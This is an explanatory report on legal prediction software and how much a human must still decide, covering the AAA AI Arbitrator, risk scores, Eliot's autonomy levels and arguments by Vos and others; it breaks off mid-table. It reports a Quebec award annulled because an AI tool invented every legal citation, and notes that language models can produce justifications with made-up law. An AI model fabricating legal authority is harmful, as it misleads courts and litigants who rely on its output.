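# When Legal Prediction Software May Decide Without a Human and When It May Not

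## What legal prediction tools do and how people control them

A legal prediction tool is software that estimates a legal outcome, a risk or an entitlement from data about a case or a person. Lawyers use these tools to predict whether a claim will succeed, criminal courts to assess whether a defendant will reoffend, and public offices to calculate what they owe a claimant. Scholars were already fitting formulas to United States Supreme Court decisions in the 1950s. Software that drafts the decision itself, with reasons, is much newer. The question of how much a person must still decide is older than this software, but the software has made it more pressing.

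A building contractor might claim that a customer owes $40,000 for extra work, and the customer might reply that nobody ordered it. If both agree, they can take the dispute to the AI Arbitrator. The National Law Review's *The AI Arbitrator Is Here* (2026) reports that the American Arbitration Association (AAA), a private body that runs arbitrations, launched it in September 2025. Arbitration is a private proceeding that ends in a binding award. According to Mondaq's *Would You Let AI Arbitrate Your Dispute?*, the contractor pays $2,500 to start and the customer has ten business days to answer. Both then upload their arguments, exhibits and legal authorities. No witness testifies, so the software relies only on these documents and what it learned in training from more than 1,500 earlier construction awards.

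The software summarises each side's case, and the parties correct the summaries. The software then drafts an award, which can cover damages, lawyers' fees and the costs of the arbitration. A human arbitrator, whom either party may reject, can approve, edit or rewrite the draft. The American Arbitration Association (2025) calls the draft a recommended award, and neither the contractor nor the customer is bound until the arbitrator issues a final award.

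### Four kinds of tool

An outcome forecaster estimates how a case will end from material that existed before the decision. A model that identifies the winner by reading the court's own judgment is not forecasting. *Legal Judgment Prediction (LJP) Amid the Advent of Autonomous AI Legal Reasoning* (Eliot, 2020) describes a model by Katz and colleagues that used only data available before each decision to predict some 28,000 Supreme Court outcomes from 1816 to 2015. "Outcome" can mean who wins, whether the parties settle or how large the penalty is, and it can refer to the first ruling or the last appeal. Some forecasters also draw on the judge's earlier rulings. France restricted this practice in 2019 by banning the reuse of identifiable data about judges to predict how they work.

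A risk score is a number that estimates how likely a person is to reoffend or miss court, rather than how a court will rule. American courts consult these scores when deciding on pre-trial detention, sentencing and parole. The best known is COMPAS, a commercial product. The scores are hard to check because a defendant held in jail cannot miss a hearing, so nobody learns whether he would have missed it if released.

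Entitlement calculators work out what the law gives a person or demands from them, such as a benefit, a tax refund or a child-support payment. Each calculation is usually meant to have one right answer, so a wrong figure is a mistake. Forecasts are different because a party with a 70% chance of winning may lose even if the software worked correctly.

The last group is language models that draft decisions, including the AI Arbitrator and the drafting tools that some courts have begun to try. They produce a written decision that looks like a lawyer's work even when the law in it is made up.

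### From past cases to a probability

Suppose a developer wants to forecast whether contractors win claims for extra work. She collects a few thousand decided claims and turns each into a row of data showing whether the customer signed a change order, whether the contractor gave notice in time, and who won. Eliot recounts that Nagel did much the same in 1963 for 149 civil liberties cases, with one punched card per case. The developer then runs a fitting procedure, which searches for the feature weights that make the computed probabilities match the known results as closely as possible. She tests those weights on cases she held back, since a model can do well on the cases it was fitted to merely by reproducing their quirks.

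A new claim then goes through the same arithmetic. With invented weights, it might run:

s = −0.5 + 2.0 × (signed order) − 1.5 × (late notice)

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

Each bracket holds 1 for yes and 0 for no, and the second line converts the sum into a probability between 0 and 1. A claim with a signed order and timely notice has s = 1.5 and a probability of about 82%. If the notice is late, s falls to 0 and the probability to 50%. The 82% means that about 82 in 100 claims with similar recorded features should succeed, provided that courts keep deciding as they did. An unrecorded fact, such as a forged signature, has no effect on the probability.

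Other models differ more in method than in principle. Katz and colleagues used a random forest, which combines the answers of many decision trees. Aletras and colleagues, in work on the European Court of Human Rights that Eliot also reviews, used models that picked out word sequences and topics associated with findings of a violation. Neural networks build their own features, which makes their weights much harder to interpret. A language model that drafts an award was trained to continue text, and it can write that the contractor wins or loses without giving a probability. Eliot warns that people tend to treat a prediction as certain when it is given without its uncertainty.

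In a rule-based system, a programmer writes down the conditions instead of fitting a model to data, and the same facts always give the same answer. A Quebec dispute involved a rule that would be easy to program. Osman, which runs a residence for adults in care, claimed C$1,225,000 from a public health authority for accommodation between 2019 and 2021. Their agreement allowed 90 days to submit a dispute, and the notice went out three years after the dispute arose, according to Blakes' *When AI Hallucinates the Law*. A two-line program would dismiss that claim, and anyone could see why. But Osman's side argued that the 90-day clause was unlawful because the law provides a three-year period, according to the judgment of the Quebec Superior Court (2026). The hard legal question was whether to apply the clause, and a program that only counts days would not detect that question.

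### When a prediction becomes a decision

A prediction tool's score of 8 out of 10 affects a case only when an official acts on it or a policy, such as "refuse if the score exceeds 7", attaches a consequence to it. Whoever sets the cut-off in such a policy in effect decides many cases in advance, probably without reading any of them. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, insist on keeping prediction, recommendation, decision and execution separate. In a bail case, the prediction is the score, the recommendation is the advice to refuse release, the decision is the refusal, and the execution is keeping the defendant in custody.

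In an invented example, 1,000 defendants are awaiting trial, and 200 of them would miss court if released. The base rate, or how often an outcome occurs among all cases of a kind, is therefore 20%. The court sets a cut-off of 7 and refuses release to anyone who scores above it.

| | Score above 7: detained | Score 7 or below: released |
|---|---|---|
| Would miss court (200) | 140 | 60 false negatives |
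| Would come to court (800) | 160 false positives | 640 |

A false positive is someone the tool flags even though the predicted outcome would not have happened, and a false negative is someone it passes even though the outcome does happen. The court in the example detains 300 people, more than half of whom would have turned up for their hearings. A lower cut-off would miss fewer absconders but detain more people needlessly. Statistics can measure that trade-off, but a person has to decide how many needless detentions are acceptable to prevent one missed hearing.

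The base rate also affects how often a flag is correct. If the tool's error rates stayed the same but only 50 of the 1,000 people would miss court, the tool would flag 35 of them and 190 of the other 950, so more than four in five detentions would be needless. Accuracy figures alone can mislead for the same reason. In the original example, the tool is correct for 780 of the 1,000 people, but predicting that everyone will come to court would be correct for 800.

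### Degrees of human control

With a human in the loop, a person must approve each output before it takes effect. The American Arbitration Association (AAA) places its own system in this category, and its *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator* says that no case is "decided solely by AI". With a human on the loop, outputs take effect without approval, but a person monitors them and can intervene. For instance, a legal aid office might let software grant routine applications while a lawyer watches the queue and stops any grants that look wrong.

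Other arrangements involve less human control. Under aggregate review, people check overall results instead of individual outputs. For example, a tax office might issue assessments automatically and check each quarter how many taxpayers appealed and won. At the lowest level of control, nobody reviews anything. Australia's Robodebt scheme came close to this. The welfare agency Centrelink automated the detection and collection of supposed overpayments, and many people received demands for money they did not owe. Every arrangement short of case-by-case approval counts as autonomous operation, because the output takes effect without a person deciding the individual case.

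*An Ontological AI-and-Law Framework for the Autonomous Levels of AI Legal Reasoning* (Eliot, 2020) reproduces an earlier ten-level scale from engineering, by Parasuraman and colleagues. At the fifth level, the computer carries out a suggestion if the human approves. At the sixth, the human has a limited time to veto it, and at the tenth, the computer acts alone and ignores the human. The scale has no level for an official who sees only quarterly totals, although that may be the only practical form of review in an office with a million files.

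Eliot adapted his scale from the car industry's levels of driving automation. It runs from 0 to 6, and he later matched each level to a form of legal prediction.

| Level | Legal reasoning by software | Form of prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No automation | None |
| 1 | Simple assistance | Rudimentary calculation |
| 2 | Advanced assistance | Complex statistics |
| 3 | Semi-autonomous | Statistics combined with symbolic reasoning |
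| 4 | Autonomous within one legal domain | Prediction within that domain |
| 5 | Autonomous across all law | Prediction across all domains |
| 6 | Superhuman | Hypothetical |

Eliot counts Level 4 as the first autonomous level, and in 2020 he put most legal prediction at Level 2. He concedes that no precise test separates neighbouring levels, and that someone could define a "domain" so narrowly that autonomy within it becomes a nearly trivial claim. A bigger limitation for anyone deciding what to permit is that the scale grades what software can do, while the loop terms describe what people allow it to do. A crude points table belongs near the bottom of Eliot's scale, yet it operates autonomously if an office refuses everyone who scores above 7 without a person reviewing their cases. The AI Arbitrator drafts whole awards in one narrow field, which at least resembles Level 4, but the AAA still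 requires a person to issue each one.

A person's presence does not guarantee much control either. In Osman's case, a human arbitrator heard the parties and dismissed the claim as out of time, but the Quebec Superior Court set his award aside in April 2026. An AI tool had invented every legal citation in the award, according to Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026), which calls the ruling the first publicly reported annulment of an award over AI-generated reasoning. The court found that the arbitrator had effectively delegated his authority and failed to verify the tool's output, as Wolters Kluwer's *ARIHQ v Santé Québec* explains. It did not forbid arbitrators to use AI. The AAA's process has more checks, but Mondaq points out that the association has published no firm guidance on how deeply its arbitrators must review a draft.

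In this report, a qualified supervisor is a person with the legal competence, information, time and authority to reject the tool's output. An override is a decision to depart from that output. The greatest threat to this supervision is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion despite contrary evidence. For example, a benefits officer might have payslips showing that a claimant earned nothing in March, but send the computer's demand for that month anyway.

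### The same forecast in different hands

Suppose a tool gives the contractor a 70% chance of winning. *Tasks and Roles in Legal AI* (Koenecke, Stiglitz and colleagues, 2025) argues that the danger of such a forecast depends on who is using it and for what. The contractor has no legal training and probably no experience of a similar claim, so he cannot tell a sound forecast from a bad one. The paper contrasts this with a list of restaurants, which he could test by eating at one. If the forecast is wrong, he may pay for a hopeless case or abandon a good one.

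His lawyer can check the number against the file and the law. According to the same analysis, she risks relying on the tool too much, losing the skill to work without it, and overlooking what the client values. For example, a contractor who wants to keep working for this customer may be better off dropping even a strong claim.

A judge's use of these tools is different in kind because the judge's errors bind people who may never have chosen the tool. Koenecke and colleagues also see a threat to deliberation. A judge must work out what the law requires in this case, which can't be determined from a forecast of how similar cases tend to end. A judge who follows a forecast also makes it come true, so a bad prediction is recorded as correct and the tool's accuracy becomes hard to measure.

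The same software can now advise a party and draft the award in its case. In March 2026 the American Arbitration Association announced a Resolution Simulator, which gives parties a non-binding assessment before they file. The association's *AI Arbitration Explained* confirms that the simulator runs on the AI Arbitrator. Dechert's *Arbitration* (2026) suggests that parties use it to rehearse their submissions. If a contractor does so and the draft award later agrees with the simulation, that agreement is not independent confirmation, because the same software produced both and may well repeat in the draft an error it made in the simulation.

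There are three main views on when a person no longer needs to be involved in each case. On the first, a qualified supervisor should approve every output until the tool can explain why it gave that output in that case. On the second, there should always be a human judge, however good the software becomes, unless the parties agree otherwise. On the third, the answer should depend on how the tool's measured errors compare with those of the people who decide such cases now.

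## The case for supervision until a tool can explain itself

The view that a person should approve every output until the tool can explain it begins with what a court owes the losing side. The full argument has five steps:

1. A court owes the losing party reasons for the result.
2. Reasons let that party decide whether to appeal, and let a higher court check the decision.
3. A model can reach the right result for the wrong reasons, so accurate results do not show that its reasons are sound.
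4. A qualified person can supply reasons for a decision and answer for them.
5. A tool may therefore only advise such a person until it can give the reasons itself.

This section reconstructs an argument that several authors defend in part, though none of those discussed below states the "until" condition outright. Zeleznikow (2023), in *The benefits and dangers of using machine learning to support making legal predictions*, calls for "human review of all decisions" alongside better explanations and better-chosen data, but does not say when that review could stop. Escott (2025), in *Duty to give AI reasons*, treats fair procedure as requiring both explainability and a human in the loop.

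### Why the loser needs reasons

Atkinson, Bench-Capon and Bollegala (2020), in *Explanation in AI and law*, review decades of work on legal software that explains itself. As Zeleznikow reports their argument, any party that loses a dispute has a right to know why, because it must choose between accepting the decision and looking for grounds of appeal. For example, a contractor who knows that his claim failed because he gave notice late can check the date on his letter or argue that the customer waived the deadline. Without that reason, he doesn't know what to challenge. Gacutan and Selvadurai, in *A statutory right to explanation for decisions generated using artificial intelligence*, similarly argue that people are less able to challenge automated decisions of any kind without a right to an explanation.

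The reasons must also address the argument the loser made. Mumford, Atkinson and Bench-Capon illustrate this in *Explaining Factor Ascription* with an American trade secrets case, Arco v. Chemcast. A program that reasons from legal factors could explain that Arco lost because it had disclosed its information to outsiders, competitors knew it, and anyone could work it out from the product. But Arco had argued that a patent covered the information, and those factors don't explain why that argument failed. The court rejected it because the patent described a recess in a grommet, and Chemcast's grommet had no such recess. Mumford and colleagues conclude that a program must be able to explain why it rejected a factor as well as why it applied one.

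Deeks (2019), in *The Judicial Demand for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, notes that American judges often have a statutory duty to justify the sentences they impose. A judge who relies partly on a risk score may be unable to justify the sentence without knowing how the tool produced the score. Deeks adds that explanations expose errors and bias, protect the standing of the courts, reduce the risk of reversal on appeal, and give defence lawyers something to challenge. Daily Journal's *The invisible co-judge* raises the problem of how an appeal court can review a decision influenced by a system that cannot explain its output.

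Deeks accepts that explanations can make a tool less accurate, expose trade secrets and be expensive to build. She wants courts to work out case by case what kind of explanation each audience needs, but does not ask them to exclude every unexplained tool in the meantime. A judge might want to know how the whole model works and how well it performs, while a defendant might want to know whether his score would have changed if he had one fewer arrest. The defendant's question is more relevant to the argument for supervision, because a description of the whole model does not tell him why he lost.

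### Right results for the wrong reasons

Zeleznikow reports a finding by Steging and colleagues that a model can be highly accurate without having learned all the conditions that determine the correct answer. Under the supervision argument, a tool therefore needs to explain itself even if its developer considers its record good enough.

Zeleznikow's example of a clear legal rule shows how this can happen. To receive the Australian age pension, a man must be at least 67 and have an income below a threshold. Suppose a developer trains a model on 1,000 past applications. Officials granted 600, refused 380 because the applicant was too young, and refused 20 older men because they earned too much. A model that learned only the age condition would match the officials' decisions in 980 of the 1,000 cases without using income at all. It would therefore grant a pension to any man aged 67 or older,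 however high his income. Its 98% accuracy would hide the missing condition, but a faithful explanation, which reports what actually produced the output, would reveal it.

Real forecasters can rely even less on the law than this. Medvedeva and colleagues, whose work Zeleznikow also reviews, predicted decisions of the European Court of Human Rights with an average accuracy of 65% using only the judges' surnames. No court could give a judge's surname as its reason for finding a violation. Lex Machina, a commercial forecaster of intellectual property cases, used information about the judge, the parties and their lawyers, but not the merits of the claim. Zeleznikow notes that it could not explain its predictions with reasons that lawyers would recognise as legal.

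Zeleznikow also reports Smith's warning that large data sets contain many patterns and that algorithms have no effective way to separate the useful ones from coincidences. The conclusion that machine learning therefore suits decision support but not decision-making may be Smith's rather than Zeleznikow's, though it fits Zeleznikow's call for human review.

One objection is that judges also reach right results for the wrong reasons. As Zeleznikow acknowledges, much legal theory holds that judges decide first and justify the decision afterwards. Mumford and colleagues do not consider this a defect. They hold that a legal explanation must be able to persuade the loser and survive an appeal, but need not report how the judge actually reached the decision. If such an explanation is enough from a judge, it is not obvious why a tool should have to meet a higher standard.

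The kind of explanation a tool must give depends on what the explanation is for. An appeal needs a legally sound justification, even if it doesn't describe how the tool reached its output. Detecting that a pension model ignores income requires an explanation of how the model actually reached its output, because a justification written afterwards could correctly cite both conditions for all 600 successful applicants. Language models can already write such justifications, sometimes with invented citations. To meet the "until" condition, a tool must therefore give reasons that are legally sound and that actually produced its output. There is a practical reason to require this of software even if nobody requires it of judges, since a judge's bad habit affects only her own cases, while a condition missing from a model affects every case the model handles.

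### Who counts as qualified

The supervisor has to give reasons that would stand up on appeal, which the tool cannot do. A job title does not guarantee this, as the unverified award in Osman's case showed.

Legal competence, in this argument, means that the supervisor could decide the case without the tool. She also needs some knowledge of the software and access to the whole file, because someone who reads only a score and a summary will not notice a fact missing from both. Daily Journal quotes Judge Howard, in Ross, as holding that a judge should understand what data an AI tool collects and what it does with them. Deeks expects judges to differ in their experience with statistical tools, so some will need training before they qualify.

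An official's time and authority depend more on the office than on the person. An official who must clear 60 files in a seven-and-a-half-hour day has seven and a half minutes for each. That may be enough to compare a payslip with a demand for repayment, but hardly enough to resolve a dispute about who ordered what on a building site. The office also gives her a reason to approve the tool's output if she must write a memo each time she overrides it but not when she approves it.

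Zeleznikow thinks that machine learning is particularly appropriate for people who have no lawyer, although they have no one qualified to check what it tells them. This is compatible with his requirement of review if that requirement applies only to binding decisions and not to advice. But a tenant can lose her claim through a bad forecast as surely as through a bad judgment, if she decides not to bring it because of the forecast. Anyone who defends supervision as a protection for the losing party therefore has to explain why she should not have it too.

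### What "until" commits its defenders to

Someone who holds this view must be willing to give up human supervision if a tool can give sound and faithful reasons for each output. Anyone who would still require a person's approval has another reason for it. Afrouzi, for example, argues in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster* that AI judges are undesirable by their nature and that technical progress would not change this.

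The condition also applies to each tool separately, and some tools may already meet it. A rule-based system can print the rules it applied to a case, and Zeleznikow accepts such a trace as an explanation. If a pension calculator prints "refused: applicant is 64, minimum age is 67", the applicant can read and check the actual reason for the refusal. On this argument, the calculator could refuse him without a supervisor today, but a neural network with a better record could not.

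Other tools may never be able to explain themselves. Wasserman Rozen, Elkin-Koren and Gilad-Bachrach (2023), in *The Case Against Explainability*, describe a persistent gap between what a meaningful right to explanation requires and what machine learning systems can deliver. *Explanation and the Right to Explanation* goes further, arguing that people want explanations for reasons that call for something "difficult, if not impossible, to extract from automated systems". It recommends judging automated decisions by their outcomes. Internet Policy Review's *Law is ready for AI, but is AI ready for law?* finds that many models claiming to offer legal reasoning with their predictions give explanations too thin to be usable. If these papers are right, supervision meant to be provisional would be permanent for most machine learning tools. Defenders of supervision could then no longer present it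 as a short wait for better software, though this would not refute their argument.

Somebody must also decide when a tool can explain itself well enough to work unsupervised. The developer has an interest in saying that it can, and so does an office that wants to save on salaries. Deeks would largely leave it to the courts to decide, case by case, what counts as a meaningful explanation. This ties the test to real disputes, but a court rules only when someone brings a challenge, and by then a tool could have decided thousands of cases on explanations that the court rejects.

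### Advice that nobody can weigh

In crime analysis and sentencing, Zeleznikow accepts software that gives advice without explaining it, because people decide what to do with the advice. *Supervising Automated Decisions* (2023), a chapter in a book on automated banks and states, argues against this arrangement because a decision-maker who does not know the reasons for a prediction cannot give it the right weight. On this view, a policy of relying on opaque software to decide how to treat people is unjustified, however closely a person is involved.

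Suppose an opaque tool puts the contractor's chance of winning at 50%, and the arbitrator finds in the file that he gave notice late. She should keep that figure if the tool has already counted the late notice, and lower it if not. If late notice takes 1.5 off the sum, as in the invented formula for the contractor's claim, the chance would fall from 50% to about 18%. She cannot tell which figure to use, and her legal training does not help, because the missing information is about the tool.

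The chapter adds that some facts should carry no weight. The questionnaire behind COMPAS, the commercial risk score, asks defendants about their usual grades at school, among other things. The chapter argues that a person should be able to avoid a burden like prison by choosing how to act, and nobody can change their past grades or their parents. A judge who suspects that such facts have raised a score should disregard it, because discounting it a little would not fix the problem. But in the Loomis case, Wisconsin's Supreme Court let judges use COMPAS scores if warnings came with them.

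The objection applies only to predictions of what a person will do. For other questions, the chapter argues that measured accuracy is enough. Its example is TrueAllele, a program that analyses mixed samples of DNA. In a Pennsylvania murder case, Commonwealth v. Foley, the defence complained that no outsider could examine the program's code, and the court replied that scientists could test its reliability without the code. The chapter agrees. It argues that if such a tool makes fewer errors than people do, and distributes them no less fairly, officials should use it consistently and without adjusting its results. If it does worse, people should decide without it "unless and until" someone has systematically revised the algorithm. In both cases, the chapter argues, there is no use for a supervisor who corrects individual predictions by feel.

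Defenders of supervision have three replies. The simplest is that the supervisor should decide the case afresh. She reads the file, reaches her own conclusion and writes her own reasons, so she never has to weigh the output. This answers the objection completely, but it saves very little work. Bex and Prakken, in *Can Predictive Justice Improve the Predictability and Consistency of Judicial Decision-Making?*, warn that judges who have to consult a prediction before deciding may feel unjustified pressure to accept it and may think less hard about the case. The supervisor should therefore probably write down her own answer before she sees the output.

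A second reply is that the tool could still have a modest use after that point, prompting the arbitrator to reread a file when it disagrees with her. Suppose that an arbitrator working alone gets 10 of 100 claims wrong. The tool disagrees with her in 20 of the 100, and in 6 of those 20 she is wrong. If she rereads the 20 files and corrects her 6 mistakes, her errors fall from 10 to 4. The tool is wrong in 18 cases, the 14 where it wrongly disagrees with her and the 4 where both are mistaken. So even a tool that is less accurate than its supervisor can improve her work, which *Supervising Automated Decisions* does not allow for. She would lose the benefit if she deferred to the tool in too many of the 14 cases where she had been right. And because the tool gives no reasons, she has to reread each file without knowing what to look for.

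Learning the tool's error rate is of limited help to the supervisor, though the last reply is that she could use it to weigh the tool's output, as a doctor might with a laboratory test. On the same figures, the tool is right in 82 of 100 cases overall, but in only 6 of the 20 (30%) where it disagrees with the arbitrator. If she deferred to it in those 20 cases because of its 82% accuracy, she would usually replace a correct decision with a wrong one.

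Bex and Prakken point out that an error rate describes a class of cases and carries over to a particular case only if nothing else relevant is known about that case. In their example, 80% of people with an Italian first name are Italian. Someone who knows only that a man is called Giovanni may reasonably put the chance that he is Italian at 80%, but not once she learns that his surname is Dutch. A judge always knows more about the case in front of her than its predicted outcome, so she can't treat the software's error rate as the chance that its prediction is wrong in that case.

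They concede that a legal system could choose to minimise errors over the long run, as a bank does when it lends by category of customer. If research showed that following the predictions led to fewer wrong decisions, they would have no objection in principle to doing so. But the obvious way to get that benefit is to follow every prediction, which would leave the supervisor with nothing to decide. The error-rate reply therefore gives little support to supervision and, if accepted, supports judging tools by their results.

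The defensible form of supervision is stricter than the phrase "human in the loop" suggests. The supervisor decides first and treats a conflicting output only as a reason to check her work. Neither the law nor the statistics can guide her in combining an unexplained score with her own impression. To use the output as evidence, she needs the explanation while she is still supervising, so a tool that cannot yet explain itself is not ready for that advisory role either.

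### When an explained decision is still wrong

A tool can explain its decision clearly and faithfully and still be wrong. A benefits calculator might report that it refused a claimant because she earned $3,000 in March, when the money belonged to someone with a similar name. The explanation helps her by showing what to dispute, but she still lacks the benefit money for food in April. In Osman's case, a program could have explained in one sentence that the claim missed the 90-day deadline, but that would not have addressed the argument that the deadline was unlawful.

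The Australian Society for Computers and Law and the Allens Hub for Technology, Law and Innovation made a joint submission to the royal commission into the Robodebt scheme. Zeleznikow, who co-wrote the submission, quotes its warning that a transparent and traceable decision is still unjust if it implements an unjust law. The two bodies favoured automating the routine parts of a decision so that people have more time for the parts that call for discretion, and they insisted that human discretion "must not be eliminated". Zeleznikow therefore offers only limited support to anyone who thinks that supervision should end as soon as a tool can explain itself.

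Bex and Prakken point out that accuracy on test cases does not show that a tool's explanations are legally acceptable, and that legal experts would have to rate the explanations. A further experiment would have to show that judges decide better when they see the explanations. Good results from both the ratings and the experiment would help a court decide whether to adopt the tool. But a judge would still have to assess each new explanation on its content, because a tool that usually explains its predictions well can still explain one badly.

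The five-step argument therefore does not establish that a tool may decide alone once it can explain itself. The tool's decisions must also be accurate enough for the kind of case, and a person with the power to change the result must hear the appeals that its explanations make possible. The argument also leaves open whether every case needs the same standard of explanation. Brożek, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The black box problem revisited*, ask whether people would accept an algorithm's judgment in a fairly simple case without at least a basic knowledge of how it reached the result. A claimant with a small refund at stake might accept less explanation in exchange for an answer this week, particularly if she could still take the case to a person afterwards.

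## The case for a human judge unless the parties agree otherwise

A claimant who can still take her case to a person has a remedy if a machine gets it wrong, but she has none once the last court has ruled. Sir Geoffrey Vos (2026), in *The implications of the development of artificial intelligence on the judiciary*, therefore argues that lawyers and judges should resist machine-made judicial decisions unless the parties give their "fully informed consent". Vos, who heads civil justice in England and Wales as Master of the Rolls, also urges judges in the same lecture to use AI to cut costs and delays. He objects to imposing a machine's decision on someone who never agreed to it, and a better explanation of the decision would not meet that objection.

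### The end of the road

Governments already use software to set pensions and benefits. Vos (2025) notes in *Keynote speech by the Master of the Rolls* that society generally accepts this, and that a person who disputes the amount can ask a court to review it. A court's decision is different because it is "the end of the road". Vos observes in *What a difference a year makes* (2025) that Parliament is unlikely to change the law to correct one mistaken award of damages in an ordinary injury claim.

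An explanation does little to help a tenant who loses her home through a mistaken final judgment, because she may understand the mistake and have no way to correct it. Good reasons are also weak evidence that a decision is correct. Vos mentions experiments in which machines produced equally compelling reasons for opposite decisions across a whole range of cases. He connects this with discretion, since two judges can sentence the same offender differently without either being wrong. If the law permits both sentences and software can produce good arguments for each, somebody still has to choose between them.

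Finality alone does not prove that a human must decide every case, as Vos acknowledges. If the loser can always appeal to a human judge, a machine could decide first without its decision being final. But appeal courts typically take the facts as the first court found them, as *The Ethics of Automating Legal Actors* (Valvoda, Thompson and colleagues, 2023) notes. Suppose a machine decides the contractor's claim for extra work and finds that the customer never ordered it. The appeal judge would probably accept that finding and consider only whether the machine applied the law correctly. The machine's finding would then be final on the only point the parties disputed. To avoid this, the human judge would have to hear the case afresh, which would reduce the saving.

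### What a person brings to the decision

Some of Vos's reasons concern the judge rather than the stage of the case. The European Convention on Human Rights guarantees a hearing before an "independent and impartial tribunal". Vos doubts that a machine can be one, because its training dictates its responses, though he sees both sides. He admits that upbringing and education shape human judges too, but replies that people already allow for this when they call a human judge impartial. This describes how people use the word and is hardly a reason to prefer a human. Vos puts more weight on emotion. A machine cannot feel sympathy or show mercy, and he believes that people value those qualities in a judge.

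He has since softened this position. He once said that people would never accept machines making decisions that call for empathy, but he now concedes that some might prefer software to decide the custody of a child because it would take the emotion out of the decision. He also recalls a school debate about speed cameras, when the prevailing view was that people would never put up with them. If opinion can shift that far, present discomfort with machine judges justifies caution but not a permanent ban.

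Vos (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Judiciary*, gives five reasons why humans will remain important to justice:

- Human judges should make the final appellate decisions about people's basic rights.
- Humans must keep developing legal principles as society changes.
- People need time, and other people's help, to understand and accept a decision that a machine reached in seconds.
- Justice depends on public confidence as well as on outcomes.
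- People will still need lawyers to explain a complicated world to them.

Only the points about final appeals and legal principles clearly require a human decision-maker. A lawyer could help the loser come to terms with a machine's ruling, and the public might come to trust a machine with a good record. Vos himself expects litigants to trust machine decisions once these prove at least as reliable as human ones.

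### Moral judgment and the growth of the law

In common-law countries such as England and the United States, a court's ruling on a new point can bind later courts, so judges make law as well as apply it. Vos fears that machine judges would stop the law from developing beyond the knowledge they were built on. For example, a model might learn from past cases how much courts award for the loss of a finger. If it then decided every new claim, and its developers retrained it on its own awards, the amount could stay the same long after people began to think it too low.

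Valvoda and colleagues make a similar argument about moral judgment. In Roe v. Wade, the abortion case, the United States Supreme Court had to weigh moral and political considerations as well as technical questions of constitutional interpretation. In such a case, a model would rely on the past law it was trained on. Its decisions would also be hard to test, because litigants, politicians and the public disagree about which moral decisions are good. A lawyer's argument is easier to assess, because it succeeds if it persuades the judge. Judges must also justify their decisions to the public, so that citizens can understand and challenge the law that governs them.

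However, Valvoda and colleagues class moral judgment and public justification as technical problems, which better models could in theory solve. On those two points they are closer to people who want supervision until a tool can explain itself than to Vos. They describe three other risks that would remain even if software did a judge's work perfectly:

- **Power.** Thousands of judges who work separately can check one another, and a few central systems could not.
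- **Speed.** A fast machine court would create and apply precedents before anyone had time to test them, so a small error in contract or land law could spread widely.
- **Accountability.** The public can identify a judge and criticise her, and she has to live under the law she makes. The administrators of a system are much less exposed to its decisions.

A state could reduce some of these risks without keeping human judges by running several independent systems and delaying when a machine's ruling binds other courts. Valvoda and colleagues recommend a diversity of adjudicators, whether human or machine. Accountability is harder to replace, because a developer who is responsible for a million decisions has not considered any of them individually.

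Bex and Prakken explain why a forecast cannot replace a judgment. A forecast suits a gambler, who wants to be right as often as possible over many bets, but in their view most legal procedures exist mainly to do justice to the party in the case at hand. If every judge followed the forecasts, mistakes in the decisions the tool had learned from could come to count as correct law. Courts usually reject claims like the contractor's, so he will probably lose, but that does not justify ruling against him.

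That argument works against forecasters but less well against a model that drafts a decision from the contract and the letters. Such a draft contains reasons about the case itself, and Bex and Prakken accept that a judge can assess a prediction by the content of its explanation. They do not show that only a human could write an acceptable judgment.

### Routine cases and habitual judges

Many disputes raise no new point of law or morals. Valvoda and colleagues describe a proposal to replace lower-tier judges, such as those in England's county courts, with software and keep human appeal judges to continue developing the law. Vos concedes that nobody can really tell him why AI should not assess damages for personal injury. Software would take a couple of minutes, while a claimant may wait two years for a judge. According to Vos, a French group, Le Club des Juristes, has also recommended considering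 algorithms for compensation claims. Vos names share valuations in shareholder disputes as another likely early use.

But someone has to recognise which cases are routine, and Osman's claim in Quebec looked routine until its lawyers challenged the 90-day clause. Human appeal judges can develop the law only if losing parties appeal, and a person who has lost $400 rarely does. A human judge in a small claim may not set a binding precedent either, but she can notice that a rule is working badly and say so in her judgment.

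Another reply is that judges also decide by habit. A judge with 40 cases on her list may impose the usual fine for the usual offence without any thought of mercy. Vos accepts that humans have conscious and unconscious biases, and he warns lawyers that it is illogical to hold AI to a different standard. This warning weakens his own case for human judges, at least where that case rests on qualities that a busy judge seldom has time to show.

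Human judges still have two advantages. A judge can depart from her habits when a defendant tells her something unexpected, and her colleagues have different habits. When two judges treat similar cases differently, lawyers notice, and an appeal court can settle the point. If one program decides all those cases the same way, there is no disagreement to reveal its mistakes. How much this is worth depends on how often judges depart from habit, and Vos gives no figures on that.

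### Consent, legislation and a prediction

Vos (2026), in *AI in Arbitration*, still expects machines to decide cases. He calls this inevitable in some fields because machine decisions will be reliable, quicker and cheaper, and he thinks that in arbitration "money will probably prevail" over human caution. He expects courts to use machines to decide routine cases first, and only where the parties agree.

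Vos's prediction is compatible with his defence of human judges if the human decision is a right that belongs to the litigant. The litigant may then give it up, much as she gives up a hearing when she settles. Vos says people should do so only "with their eyes open", with fully informed consent, and after legislation that follows a careful public debate.

In court, consent would not be enough without the legislation, because in Vos's view the right to a human judge is part of the constitutional settlement. Two parties to an injury claim, for example, could not simply agree to let a computer assess the damages. Legislators would also have to decide whether every case should keep a final appeal to a human. Vos adds that most countries have not yet built the necessary models or tested them for reliability and bias, so a tool's results matter on this view as well.

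Arbitration is a simpler case because the parties already choose their procedure, their law and their tribunal. Vos sees no reason in principle to stop "competent commercial parties" from choosing a machine. Arbitral awards also do not bind later courts, so replacing a human arbitrator with a machine does little additional harm to the law.

The parties' consent is a weaker reason to let software decide when the decision affects someone who has not consented. Two parents might agree to let software decide where their child will live, but the child has not agreed. Vos asks whether an offender should be able to choose a machine for sentencing, but the victim and the public also have an interest in the sentence. The rule works best for disputes about money between two parties.

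Vos finds it hardest to distinguish decisions that a machine makes from decisions that it only assists. If a judge receives 1,000 machine recommendations, he expects pressure of time and money to lead her to approve them. In practice, a machine would then be deciding the cases of litigants who never agreed to it.

### The AI Arbitrator, step by step

The AI Arbitrator is close to that line. The service was announced in September 2025 and opened to construction cases on 3 November, according to the American Arbitration Association's *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025). The association's *AI Arbitrator* describes the process and what the parties see of it.

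| Step | What happens | What the parties see |
|---|---|---|
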